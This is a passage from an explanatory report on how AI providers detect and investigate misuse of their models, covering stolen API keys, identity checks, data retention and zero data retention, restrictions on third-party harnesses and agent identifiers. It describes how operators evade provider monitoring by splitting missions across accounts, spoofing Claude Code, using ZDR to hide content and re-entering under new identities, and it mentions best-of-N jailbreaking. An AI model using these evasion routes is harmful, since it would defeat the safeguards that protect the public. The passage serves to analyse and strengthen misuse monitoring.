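GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group in Anthropic's report, did much the same. It stole production keys from an AI vendor, automatically switched from its own keys to the stolen ones, and used them against the vendor and unrelated targets at the same time. Anthropic says attackers can sell stolen credentials, use them to get computing power at someone else's expense, and conceal who they are, because the provider attributes the activity to the legitimate owner.

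Resellers also use stolen credentials. Another group, GTG-50021, offered cheap access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software stole the customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. An account opened by a legitimate user could therefore end up serving a reseller's customers.

Okta recommends that AI providers replace permanent keys with credentials that expire quickly, which would give a thief less time to use a stolen one. This would help less if the thief still had access to the victim's computer, because malware like GTG-50021's could collect each new credential.

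### What an identity check can settle

Identity verification is one of the outside signals that could make a new account harder to open. Okta reports that in April 2026 Anthropic said it would check some new accounts through Persona, an identity-verification company. The check involves a government-issued document and a live selfie. Anthropic's September report says its systems can also require a check when they detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country. Anthropic bans accounts that fail to complete the check.

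If the operator had to verify all 12 accounts, using the same passport for each would link them much more reliably than similar prompts would. Using different identities would require 12 documents and 12 people willing to appear on camera, or some way of defeating the checks. The need for separate identities would be a serious obstacle for a network that needs thousands of accounts, but a smaller one for an operator who needs 12.

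Less intrusive sign-up controls have the same limitation. Okta recommends passkeys, which are login credentials tied to a device, because they make it harder for bots to create accounts in bulk, but acknowledges that they won't stop a determined person from creating an account by hand.

Criminals have also defeated identity checks on other companies' services. According to Anthropic, GTG-50020 automated the verification steps for accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, then stored the accounts for later use. The group also sent victims to imitation websites that passed their details to a real identity check. When the victims completed the check, the group captured their documents and the verified session. These cases did not involve Anthropic's checks, but they show that a verified account may not belong to the person using it.

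Someone using a stolen API key avoids the sign-up check if the key's owner has already passed it. Company accounts can also hide who is using them. A provider may know which business opened an account but not which employee, customer or program sent a particular request. MiniMax, for example, ran a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it, so checking the shell company's registration might not have revealed MiniMax's involvement.

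Verification mostly burdens legitimate users. Some people have no accepted document, and journalists or dissidents may have good reasons not to give one to an AI company. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers, but how well this works depends on how accurately the provider identifies them. If the provider demanded documents from both accounts in each of the 20,000 false links in the earlier example, it could inconvenience up to 40,000 legitimate customers while looking for one operator's 12 accounts.

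Verification also can't show that the people who pass it are working separately. If 12 real people each verified an account and ran five server checks, the provider would know their names but not whether they were independent contractors or members of one group who sent all 60 results to the same person.

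## Deciding what to keep and who may read it

A provider can link today's session with one from last month only if it kept some record of the earlier session. Any records it keeps may help an investigator, but a thief, a prying employee or a court could also obtain them.

### Five options

In the earlier example, a provider handles a million sessions, and 60 of them check servers as part of a harmful mission. The provider could keep full transcripts, summaries, numerical features, only the sessions its detector flags, or nothing.

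| What the provider keeps | What it can investigate later | What a leak, an insider or a court order could expose |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Full transcripts | Nearly everything the model read or wrote, including details that seemed unimportant at the time | Source code, passwords and personal data from all million sessions |
| Summaries | The apparent aim of each session, and any names the summary includes | Who was working on what, including unreleased products and unfixed security flaws |
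| Numerical features | When the account was active, how many sessions it ran and which tools they used | Working patterns, but little content |
| Flagged sessions only | About 3 of the 60 server checks, at a 5% detection rate | About 1,003 transcripts, 1,000 of them from legitimate work |
| Nothing | Only what a session contains while it is running | No past sessions, though billing and account records remain |

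Numerical features preserve the pattern of an account's work but not its purpose. The server checks and the library migration would both appear as 60 short sessions using the same few tools. A provider could add a keyed hash of each server's name, a code that can be reproduced only with a secret key. If a company later reported a break-in, the provider could compute the code for that company's server and see whether the account had checked it, without storing a readable list of targets. But someone who stole both the hashes and the key could test names the same way. Embeddings carry a different risk, because someone can sometimes reconstruct much of a short text from its embedding.

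Keeping only flagged sessions cuts the number of stored transcripts by about 99.9%, but the provider loses the 57 checks that would have shown what the other three were part of. The transcripts it keeps may also be unusually sensitive, since a detector for cyber misuse is likely to flag legitimate work on security flaws.

A short retention period protects better against a single theft than against a long-running one. A thief who copies a 30-day log once gets 30 days of data, but an insider who copies it every month eventually gets everything.

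### A 45-day mission in a 30-day window

Suppose the operator uses one account and spreads the 60 checks evenly over 45 days, or four every three days. The provider deletes transcripts after 30 days but keeps the account's features: the time and length of each session, the tools it used and whether the detector flagged it.

| When the provider investigates | Transcripts it still has | Sessions visible in the account features |
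| :- | :- | :- |
| Day 45, when the mission ends | 40 | 60 |
| Day 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Day 75 or later | 0 | 60 |

The provider can still notice the mission after deleting the transcripts, because it keeps the flags. Under the two-flag rule from the earlier example, it still has an 81% chance of catching the mission. Deleting the flags after 30 days as well would lower that chance only to about 78%, because two flags in a 45-day mission usually come within 30 days of each other.

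Deletion would help a slower mission much more. At two checks a month, the same 60 checks would take two and a half years, and a provider that deleted its flags after 30 days would catch the mission only about 13% of the time. Keeping the flags would bring that back up to 81%, but false flags would also build up, so busy accounts would need a higher threshold.

Deletion does more damage to the investigation that follows. On day 45, a reviewer could read 40 checks, enough to see that the servers belong to unrelated organisations. The features would reveal 20 earlier sessions of the same kind but not which servers they targeted, so the provider couldn't warn the owners.

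An investigation may also start after the mission ends. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources, as well as internal detection tools, among the ways the company learns of misuse. If a victim reports a break-in on day 80, no transcripts remain, and the features could fit a software migration equally well. If the provider had also kept flagged sessions for longer, it would have about three transcripts. That is not much evidence, but a reviewer could ask the account's owner why the account was checking those three servers.

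### Current terms

The providers' standard terms differ by product. The ChatGPT and Gemini terms in this table date from 2025 and may have changed since.

| Service | How long the provider keeps prompts and replies | Exceptions and human review |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude consumer plans, including Claude Code | 30 days, or up to five years if the user allows training | Up to two years for flagged content |
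| Claude API and Claude Code for businesses | Up to 30 days | Up to two years for flagged content |
| Anthropic's most capable models, for businesses, since 9 June 2026 | 30 days | Longer for flagged content. Approved reviewers can read it, and Anthropic logs their access |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it or OpenAI considers it necessary to prevent harm |
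| ChatGPT consumer plans (2025) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Longer for legal or security reasons |
| Gemini API, paid (2025) | 55 days for abuse monitoring | Authorised staff could review flagged content |
| Gemini consumer apps (2025) | 18 months by default | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers had read |

Anthropic's descriptions of how long it keeps API data by default don't quite match. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says that Anthropic deletes prompts and replies within 30 days. *API and data retention* says that Anthropic doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. A cautious customer would assume that Anthropic keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days.

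According to BAA Atlas' *Does Claude train on your data?*, an unofficial guide, Anthropic has trained on consumer chats and coding sessions since 28 August 2025 unless the user opts out. The terms that apply to Codex depend on the login, so the same task can fall under a company's API agreement or its ChatGPT plan.

Some features keep data longer than the standard period. Anthropic's Compliance API gives businesses access to records of their employees' use, including transcripts of local Claude Code sessions, which last six years unless the company sets a shorter period. OpenAI's API can store whole conversations for its customers, and OpenAI keeps these until the customer deletes them.

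### What zero data retention leaves out

Zero data retention (ZDR) limits what the provider stores, but the provider still examines prompts and replies. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's existing safety systems evaluate each interaction individually for ZDR customers. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under ZDR to enforce its usage policy. It can therefore count an account's flags over time, but it can't later read the sessions that its classifiers didn't flag.

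The main exceptions to Anthropic's ZDR are:

- **Flagged content.** Anthropic may keep prompts and replies for up to two years if its automated systems flag a session, and it may also keep data where the law requires.
- **Other logins.** ZDR applies to an organisation that Anthropic has approved. Anthropic warns that if a developer signs in to Claude Code with a personal account or another organisation's API key, ZDR doesn't cover those sessions.
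- **Features that need storage.** Batch processing keeps data for 29 days, and uploaded files can remain until someone deletes them. Anthropic doesn't generally block ZDR customers from using such features, so an engineer could step outside the arrangement by accident.
- **Outside tools.** A third-party service that the agent connects to follows its own retention policy.
- **Usage data.** If a company leaves Claude Code's metrics on, Anthropic may keep its usage statistics.

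OpenAI makes similar exceptions. US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so when its systems flag an image as such, it keeps the image for manual review. ZDR also doesn't affect OpenAI's logs of administrative events, such as creating an API key. Consumers can't get ZDR from either company. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that ZDR never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans.

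### The case for keeping less

A coding agent's requests can contain source code, passwords and customers' personal data. A month of transcripts from a bank could include much of its software and the security flaws its engineers were fixing. An attacker who stole a provider's logs could use them against many companies.

Almost everything in those logs belongs to people who have done nothing wrong; in the example, 99.994% of sessions are legitimate. Keeping all the logs could reduce those people's privacy without exposing a careful operator. If the provider can't link the operator's accounts, Sun and colleagues' argument about identical records applies however long it keeps the logs.

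A provider also can't guarantee that it will delete logs on schedule. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an example from The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. The order also covered API customers without ZDR, and OpenAI had to keep new data until late September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute. OpenAI said the preservation order didn't affect ZDR customers because the company had never stored their data.

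Providers can also change the terms. When Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for its most capable models in June 2026, businesses with ZDR had to turn retention on to use them. The same article reports that many declined. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test for AI models, refused to run its verified tests of Claude Fable 5 because they would have exposed its private questions. The article also criticizes both companies for not publishing the exact criteria for what they consider unsafe, so customers can't predict when someone might read their prompts.

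European law supports collecting less. The General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, which is known as data minimisation. It also forbids organisations to keep data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. Neither rule forbids security logs, and the regulation recognises fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests. But a provider has to justify keeping transcripts if features would be enough, or keeping them for 30 days if ten would do. The regulation covers only personal data, so it doesn't protect a trade secret in source code, but it does cover the names and e-mail addresses that code often contains.

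### The case for keeping more

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits hundreds of slightly reworded versions of a request until the model answers one. A classifier that judges each version separately could miss the series. Retention can also protect innocent customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* points out that a provider can hardly detect that a company's credentials have been stolen without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

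Stored data also lets investigators search for things they weren't looking for when the requests arrived. For its September 2026 report, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, some of which could have had both civilian and military uses. Most were ordinary civilian science, so a search like this can expose a lot of innocent work to investigators.

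Anthropic's investigation of the blocked chikungunya grant application led to an operator whose platform served life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. The operator sent their traffic through US infrastructure and deliberately used a ZDR service to hide the content. The platform's developers were easier to observe because they used Claude through resellers and fake accounts outside the ZDR channel. In those sessions, they described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to blocks by Claude's safety classifiers.

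Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed its traffic. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists still reached Claude through companies with zero data retention (ZDR). The chikungunya research also continued, with Claude providing editorial help.

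The case shows that someone running a covert service can use ZDR to hide what its customers are doing. It also suggests that developers' accounts can reveal a platform even when its users' sessions leave no transcripts. But it doesn't prove that retention would have kept the operator out, because the operator returned through new accounts, including consumer subscriptions that didn't have ZDR. Transcripts from the scientists' sessions might have helped Anthropic recognise their projects when the scientists returned, but Anthropic would still have had to find the new route.

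The case is also limited evidence about live classifiers under ZDR, because Anthropic says the blocked request "would have normally been routed through" the platform, which suggests that it arrived another way. One platform also can't show how often ZDR customers misuse the arrangement. The possible harm is uncertain too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic's Klein said the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, but found it concerning that a military institution was doing it.

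### Reading less of what is stored

A provider can store data while limiting what its staff see. Clio, which Anthropic published in December 2024, was an early system of this kind. A language model extracted the topic and other features of each conversation, and Clio grouped similar conversations. A model then described each group without personal details. Clio discarded groups that were too small, so analysts saw only patterns that many people shared. Clio uncovered a network of automated accounts that produced spam for search engines, even though their individual conversations didn't necessarily break Anthropic's rules.

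Clio's minimum group size protects individuals, but it would hide one operator's 60 server checks. Hierarchical summarisation, which Anthropic described two months later, can report on a single user, so it is better at finding a mission but gives the user less privacy. Clio also excluded customers with ZDR agreements, so it couldn't have revealed what the chikungunya platform's users were doing through the ZDR service.

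Providers can also let staff read transcripts only after a flag. Anthropic says that, for its most capable models, no staff can read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example when an automated system flags possible harm. A log that the reviewers can't alter records every access, and eligible customers can receive audit logs of access to their data. These controls make snooping riskier for employees but don't protect transcripts from a court order.

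A provider has to decide how many sessions one flag allows a reviewer to open. If reviewers can open only flagged sessions, they see three of the 60 server checks and have little basis for judging them. If one flag opens the whole account, a single mistaken flag could expose all 6,000 of a company's legitimate sessions. A provider could instead start with the flagged sessions, then check summaries of the others, and open more transcripts only if the summaries also look suspicious.

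OpenAI can impose retention on particular ZDR customers by making certain models ineligible for ZDR. Under Private Retention, it stores the customer's content in encrypted logs, which its staff don't read unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it can keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. In both cases, OpenAI must notify the customer in writing beforehand. The notice is fair to innocent customers, but it could also give a customer who is misusing the models time to stop before the logging begins.

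### Retention only for the most capable models

Anthropic's June 2026 rule applies to its Covered Models, which include Fable and Mythos. A company with ZDR can turn on retention for one workspace, use a Covered Model there, and keep ZDR in the others. An engineer could then use Fable on public code without changing the terms for the payments service. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the retained data stays with the cloud company.

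The rule concentrates storage on the models Anthropic expects could do the most harm, but operators can do a lot of harm with weaker models. All the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and only one, a distillation case, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. Fable 5 had been available for less than three of the nine months the report covers, so it is too early to conclude that attackers avoid it. Still, retaining data only for Covered Models would have added little to those investigations.

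In an August 2026 risk report, quoted in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors didn't follow. On 19 August, OpenAI said it believed it could safely offer its most advanced models to businesses without retaining their data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic announced an alternative to its rule.

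### Leaving the logs with the customer

Both companies' alternatives keep the records for safety monitoring in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI calls its system Private Safety Processing and began rolling it out on 22 September 2026, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by an AI consultancy. It works in four steps:

1. A classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it.
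2. The system encrypts the prompt and reply and writes them to the customer's cloud storage for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record, but no copy.
3. Automated systems examine related interactions together.
4. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives its category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the content with OpenAI, for example to appeal against a decision.

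Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, analyses a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials. It sends flags to the customer, whose own staff can review them. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers, many of which had rules about who could see certain material, such as privileged legal documents. While preparing the system, Anthropic gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

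These arrangements reduce what an employee or thief at the provider could obtain, but the provider's software still has to read the text. In August, the DeepLearning.AI article stressed this difference and objected that neither company had explained how its system worked. OpenAI has since published a white paper and an implementation guide. In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are a challenge because they could change what the software reads or reports. Even if the customer stores the records, a court could order the customer to produce them.

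Sending alerts to the customer makes sense when someone has stolen its API key, but is less useful when the customer is the suspect. If the chikungunya platform had reached Claude through a company using Anthropic's new system, that company would have received the alerts. An honest company could have cut the platform off, but one that was part of the scheme would have learned what to hide. In OpenAI's design, OpenAI also receives a signal, so it can act without the customer's cooperation. But unless the customer shares more, OpenAI has to decide without reading any of the sessions whether to restrict the account.

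## Deciding which harnesses to allow

A provider can also decide which software may connect to its models. If it accepted requests only from its own agent, it could expect every request to carry that agent's identifiers. In 2026, Anthropic and Google restricted third-party harnesses' use of subscription logins, but Anthropic still lets any harness use its API.

### From the January block to the current rules

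In early 2026, a Claude subscription cost between $20 and $200 a month and allowed use up to a limit, while the API charged for every token. Subscribers log in through OAuth, a standard way to give a program access to an account without sharing the password. OpenCode and some other harnesses used these logins by sending Anthropic's servers technical details that identified them as Claude Code.

In January, Anthropic blocked third-party harnesses that spoofed Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness", according to the technology news site VentureBeat. The new safeguards also banned some users automatically because their accounts had triggered abuse filters. Shihipar acknowledged that these bans were a mistake, and Anthropic began reversing them but kept the block on the harnesses.

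Anthropic then clarified in its documentation that developers of products that use Claude should use API keys and may not route requests through their users' subscription logins. According to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, this caused an outcry because tools such as NanoClaw set up new users to connect through those logins. Anthropic responded that nothing was changing.

On 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plan limits for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run around the clock and take instructions through messaging apps. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to extend the change to all third-party harnesses within weeks. Subscribers could still run OpenClaw with an API key or pay for "extra usage" on top of their plan. Anthropic gave them a one-time credit worth a month's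 subscription.

In May, Anthropic announced a different arrangement, to start on 15 June. Subscribers would get a monthly credit of $20 to $200, depending on their plan, to spend on third-party harnesses at API prices (VentureBeat, 2026). The credit would also have replaced the ordinary plan limits for `claude -p`, the command that orchestrators use to launch Claude Code. Theo Browne, whose team makes a coding app called T3 Code, said people who used such apps would get 25 times less use out of their Claude subscriptions.

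Anthropic paused the plan on the day it was due to start. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) said that the Agent SDK, `claude -p` and third-party apps still drew on subscription limits. Yet three weeks later, Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, quoted a warning in Pi, another third-party harness, that Anthropic charged per token for using Pi even when users logged in with a subscription.

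These statements are consistent if "third-party apps" means programs that launch Claude Code, not harnesses that replace it. Browne's complaint supports this reading, because T3 Code could lose its share of the plan limits in June only if it still had that share after April. nurguteszeug's *T3 Code* (2026), written by a user in September, describes the app as a front end for Claude Code and Codex. The user chose it because they might lose their account if they used a Claude subscription in Pi.

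Anthropic's current rules let subscribers sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, even on another company's platform. Anthropic says its advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage", and reserves the right to enforce its restrictions without notice. Since 7 October, the Max, Ultra and Team plans have also included monthly API credits, which subscribers could presumably use with a third-party harness.

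### OpenAI's and Google's policies

OpenAI lets people use their ChatGPT subscriptions in other companies' harnesses. For example, users of the code editor Zed can sign in with ChatGPT to run Zed's own agent on OpenAI's models, and Zed's makers thank OpenAI for supporting this. The permission seems to have started informally. Users replying to a Hacker News comment by Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, said that OpenAI employees had approved such logins in social media posts, but the users weren't sure whether the company had announced a policy.

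OpenAI does object to people sharing or reselling a subscription. In August 2026, some Codex users complained that their limits had changed. IT之家's *OpenAI 回应 Codex 使用限制* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that reselling access through a tool called sub2api had triggered OpenAI's risk controls. A machine-written summary, DoNews' *OpenAI回应Codex限额异常* (2026), adds that the tool turned subscriptions into API traffic that several people could share, and that people who signed in normally through Pi or OpenCode were unaffected.

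Google is stricter. In February 2026, it disabled the accounts of people who had connected OpenClaw through their login for Antigravity, Google's coding tool, including some who were paying $250 a month. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, Google blamed "malicious usage" for slowing the service, but also said that some of the users hadn't known this was against the rules. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user posted a reply in which support cited a "zero tolerance policy" and said the suspension also covered Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Google later promised clear steps for restoring restricted accounts but kept its ban on third-party tools, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

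| Provider | Subscription login in a harness that replaces the agent | Outside program that launches the provider's own agent |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Anthropic | Developers may not route requests through users' plans. In July 2026, Pi warned users that Anthropic charged them by the token | Allowed within plan limits if the user signs in to unmodified Claude Code |
| OpenAI | Allowed, but not for resale or sharing | Allowed |
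| Google | Prohibited with an Antigravity login | Unclear |

It is unclear whether Google allows third-party harnesses to launch its own agent, because its terms prohibit "third party software, tools, or services" but give only OpenClaw's use of an Antigravity login as an example. *Is invoking the official Antigravity CLI (agy --print) from a third-party developer* asks Google whether the prohibition also covers a program that runs the unmodified Antigravity client and never accesses the login.

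OpenAI's rule has an advantage for monitoring because a person who signs in to OpenCode with their own subscription still has their own account, so OpenAI can judge their sessions together. Sharing a subscription mixes several people's sessions, as a reseller relay does. OpenAI's policy may also be a way to win customers. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free Codex use while Anthropic was tightening its limits. It also predicts that every provider will eventually move away from unlimited use.

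### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic and its staff have given several reasons for the restrictions, which raise different problems.

Shihipar said that unauthorised harnesses introduce bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic can't properly diagnose. Claude Code's metrics would help, but a harness that replaces Claude Code doesn't send them.

A provider that expects subscription traffic to come from Claude Code may treat traffic with a different pattern as abuse. An abuse filter that reacts to the wrong thing can harm legitimate customers, as the mistaken bans in January show.

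**Support.** When a third-party harness fails, its users may blame Claude and expect Anthropic to help.

**Computing costs.** In an email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), Anthropic said third-party tools put "an outsized strain on our systems". Much of this strain comes from how the tools use the prompt cache, which stores results that a provider can reuse when the opening of a prompt is unchanged. If a harness deletes an old test result near the start of a conversation, the provider has to process everything after it again. Willison (2026) quotes a Claude Code team member saying that the team builds its whole harness around the cache and treats a low rate of reuse as an incident.

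Galileo, an AI software company, compared costs in 167 of its own sessions. Claude Code took 92.7% of its prompts from the cache and cost about 2 cents per turn. OpenClaw took 23.8% from the cache and cost about 6 cents per turn, although its prompts were roughly a quarter as long. The comparison shows how a shorter prompt can cost more when less of it comes from the cache, though the sample included just 17 Claude Code sessions and the two agents may have been doing different work.

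Some estimates of the cost seem high for a typical user. The Next Web says a single OpenClaw agent could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of computing a day at API prices. At Galileo's estimate of 6 cents per turn, which assumes the mid-priced model Sonnet 4.6, even $1,000 would require about 16,700 turns, or one every five seconds all day. A more expensive model would take fewer turns. But an agent could cost far less than $1,000 a day and still exceed the price of a $200 monthly plan.

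### Does the rule favour Claude Code?

Critics see the restrictions as a way to protect Anthropic's own product. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its closed harness and then locking out open source. He had joined OpenAI in February, so he had a commercial interest in the dispute. One Hacker News commenter argued that subscribers had already paid for a certain amount of use, which Anthropic can measure no matter which software they use. The commenter added that an outside developer might write a safer or more efficient agent.

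Anthropic allows third-party harnesses to use Claude with an API key, even though they still send no Claude Code telemetry, can still produce unusual traffic, and can still fail in ways that users blame on Claude. The first three reasons therefore don't justify keeping third-party harnesses out altogether. They are better reasons to stop a harness from pretending to be Claude Code. If a harness identified itself honestly, Anthropic could apply suitable abuse filters and tell the harness's users to take their problems to its developer.

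Cost does explain why the restriction applies only to subscriptions. When an inefficient harness wastes computing, API customers pay for the waste themselves, whereas Anthropic pays for it on a subscription. But a provider that wanted to favour its own agent could impose the same restriction, offering that agent at a flat rate and charging users of competing agents by the token.

The rule also excludes efficient harnesses. The investor Tunguz argues that the code editor Cursor uses the same caching techniques as Claude Code, so another developer's harness can be just as efficient. If cost were the only concern, Anthropic could limit how much computing each subscriber uses and let subscribers choose their harness.

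There is also evidence against a purely anticompetitive motive. According to *Prompt Caching as a First-Class Constraint in Harness Engineering* (2026), one of Claude Code's main developers proposed changing OpenClaw to delete the newest tool results first, so that more of the prompt stays unchanged and can be reused. Anthropic also lets apps such as T3 Code, which compete with its own interface, launch Claude Code within plan limits. Cost is therefore a convincing reason to restrict heavy use, but restricting it by harness also gives Claude Code an advantage that a limit on computing wouldn't.

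The restriction may even reduce what Anthropic can see. As Junaid points out, a Claude subscription works only on Anthropic's own servers. A customer who has to pay by the token can get the same models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, where Anthropic doesn't normally receive the prompts. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that some users responded to the April change by looking into models that run on their own computers, where no provider receives the prompts.

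### How a server recognises a harness

The type of credential is the first clue to which client sent a request. A subscription token should come from Claude Code or another Anthropic app, while an API key could come from almost any program, so Anthropic has more reason to check the client closely when it receives a subscription token.

The client may also identify itself in the technical details of the request. This is useful when the identification is accurate, but the January dispute arose because some harnesses identified themselves as Claude Code. The server can check the stated identity against the standing instructions and tool definitions in the prompt.

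Searching prompts for characteristic strings can also go wrong. In spring 2026, some Claude Code users found that Anthropic had charged them for extra usage when their subscriptions should have covered the work. Shihipar, writing on Hacker News as trq_, confirmed a bug and promised everyone affected a full refund and credits equal to their monthly subscription. Another commenter quoted his earlier post, in which he blamed a "bug with the 3rd party harness detection" and the way Claude Code copies a project's git status into its standing instructions.

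According to other commenters, the detector had reacted to the file name `HERMES.md` in a project's Git history (the record of changes to its code), apparently because Hermes is the name of an agent similar to OpenClaw. These users were running Claude Code, so the detector had mistaken text from their projects for evidence of a different harness. It would make fewer such mistakes if it checked only the parts of the prompt that the harness's developer writes.

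Several commenters objected to Anthropic silently changing the billing after a match and said it should have refused the request with an error message. Customers would then have learned about the mistake before they spent any money. One commenter suggested that Anthropic might have kept quiet to avoid showing people how to get around the restriction, but the secrecy also made it harder for innocent customers to find out what had gone wrong.

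### Why the harness doesn't reveal the mission

The library migration and the 60 harmful server checks could both use the same harness, either Claude Code or OpenCode. A provider that recognises the harness knows which program assembled the prompts, but the list of targets is in the orchestrator. When an orchestrator launches Claude Code, Anthropic can correctly identify Claude Code without knowing what launched it.

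Suppose the harmful sessions use a harness that also accounts for 1% of legitimate sessions. If the provider somehow knew this and could recognise the harness without error, it could narrow its search from a million sessions to about 10,060. The harmful mission's 60 sessions would make up 0.6% of those, a hundred times their original share, but the provider would still have to search through about 10,000 legitimate sessions.

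A home-made harness is more distinctive. If several accounts send standing instructions that appear nowhere else, the provider has some evidence that one operator controls them, but it still has to find out what that operator is doing.

Allowing only first-party agents would also fail to prevent a lot of misuse, since most of the actors in Anthropic's study of banned cyber accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent.

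### Asking customers to identify their work

Someone who knows more about the mission could give the provider some of the missing information. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal of this kind. It covered agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, as well as the risks that these systems could harm privacy and concentrate power in whoever controls them. Providers have since built several kinds of identifier, but each depends on someone being honest.

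**End-user identifiers.** A business can label each customer's requests with a stable code, as with OpenAI's safety identifier, and the code doesn't have to contain a name.

OpenCode responded to the January block by launching a $200-a-month service that reportedly sent customers' requests through a business API gateway. People who had used their own Claude accounts could then reach Anthropic through a shared one. If 1,000 customers each ran 60 sessions, the provider would see 60,000 sessions from one account. Accurate labels would let the provider separate these into 1,000 groups of 60 and apply the two-flag rule as it does to individual accounts.

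The business has to label its customers honestly and consistently. It also has to notice if one customer signs up several times, because the provider would otherwise treat that customer as several people. Anthropic applies its Usage Policy to the end users of products built on Claude, but without labels it may not be able to tell which user broke the rules.

**Mission identifiers.** An orchestrator could create a random code for each mission and attach it to every session, much as Claude Code's optional tracing already allows. The provider could then group all 60 library sessions without learning why the company was replacing the library.

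If an operator honestly used one code for 60 server checks spread over 12 accounts, the provider could treat the checks as a single group. In the earlier example, this would raise the chance of catching the mission from 24% to 81%. But the operator controls the orchestrator, so one trying to hide a mission could leave out the code or use a different one for each session. The provider couldn't treat a missing code as evidence of harm unless most legitimate harnesses sent one.

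The codes would be more useful for clearing innocent customers. A reviewer who saw 60 sessions with the same code could check whether they all concerned one company's software. The codes could also help reveal a stolen key if the company labelled all its automated work and told the provider which codes were valid. A thief's sessions would then stand out unless the thief had also stolen a code.

A company that hosts the orchestrator could assign the codes itself. The provider would then have to trust the host instead of the operator, but the operator could still split the mission into several jobs and submit them separately.

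**Signed agent identities.** A digital signature is harder to imitate than a name in a request. The harness's developer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The developer's server signs each request with the private key, and the provider uses the public key to check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since.

This works best when the private key stays on a server that the developer controls. If the harness runs entirely on the user's machine, the key is there too, so a signature is weaker evidence that the official program sent the request. One commenter in the billing dispute suggested using signatures to reserve subscriptions for Anthropic's apps, but acknowledged that this would be hard to enforce completely.

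The key's owner must protect it and sign only genuine requests. Someone also has to check who owns the key, because anyone can create a key pair under any name. OpenAI includes agent identity among its controls for the persistent agents it runs internally, but checking identity is much easier there because OpenAI also deploys the agents. A valid signature identifies only who vouches for the agent, not the agent's task. The same signed agent could work on the library migration in the morning and the server checks in the afternoon.

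**Conditions on hosts.** Some companies run Claude Code on their own platforms for customers to use. Unless Anthropic agrees otherwise, these hosts must leave the program unmodified and keep all its login methods. Each customer must use their own API key, Claude subscription or cloud credential, and the host may not pay for or resell their usage.

These conditions keep the host's customers in separate accounts, so Anthropic doesn't need the host to label them. Customers with a cloud credential may be visible only to the cloud company. The host has to follow the rules, and Anthropic can partly check that it does, because pooling many customers in one account would leave signs in the traffic. Customers also have to be honest about who they are, and one person could still open several accounts.

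The host may know more about a mission than Anthropic does, especially if it also runs the customer's orchestrator. The published conditions don't require the host to share that information or to attach a mission identifier. An operator who runs everything on their own machines doesn't need a host.

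## What published disruption reports show

Providers have caught some operators who split up their missions, and they describe some of these cases in disruption reports, which are published accounts of misuse they found and stopped. These reports are the main public evidence of how monitoring works against real operators, but each company writes about its own monitoring and chooses which cases and details to include.

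### GTG-1002

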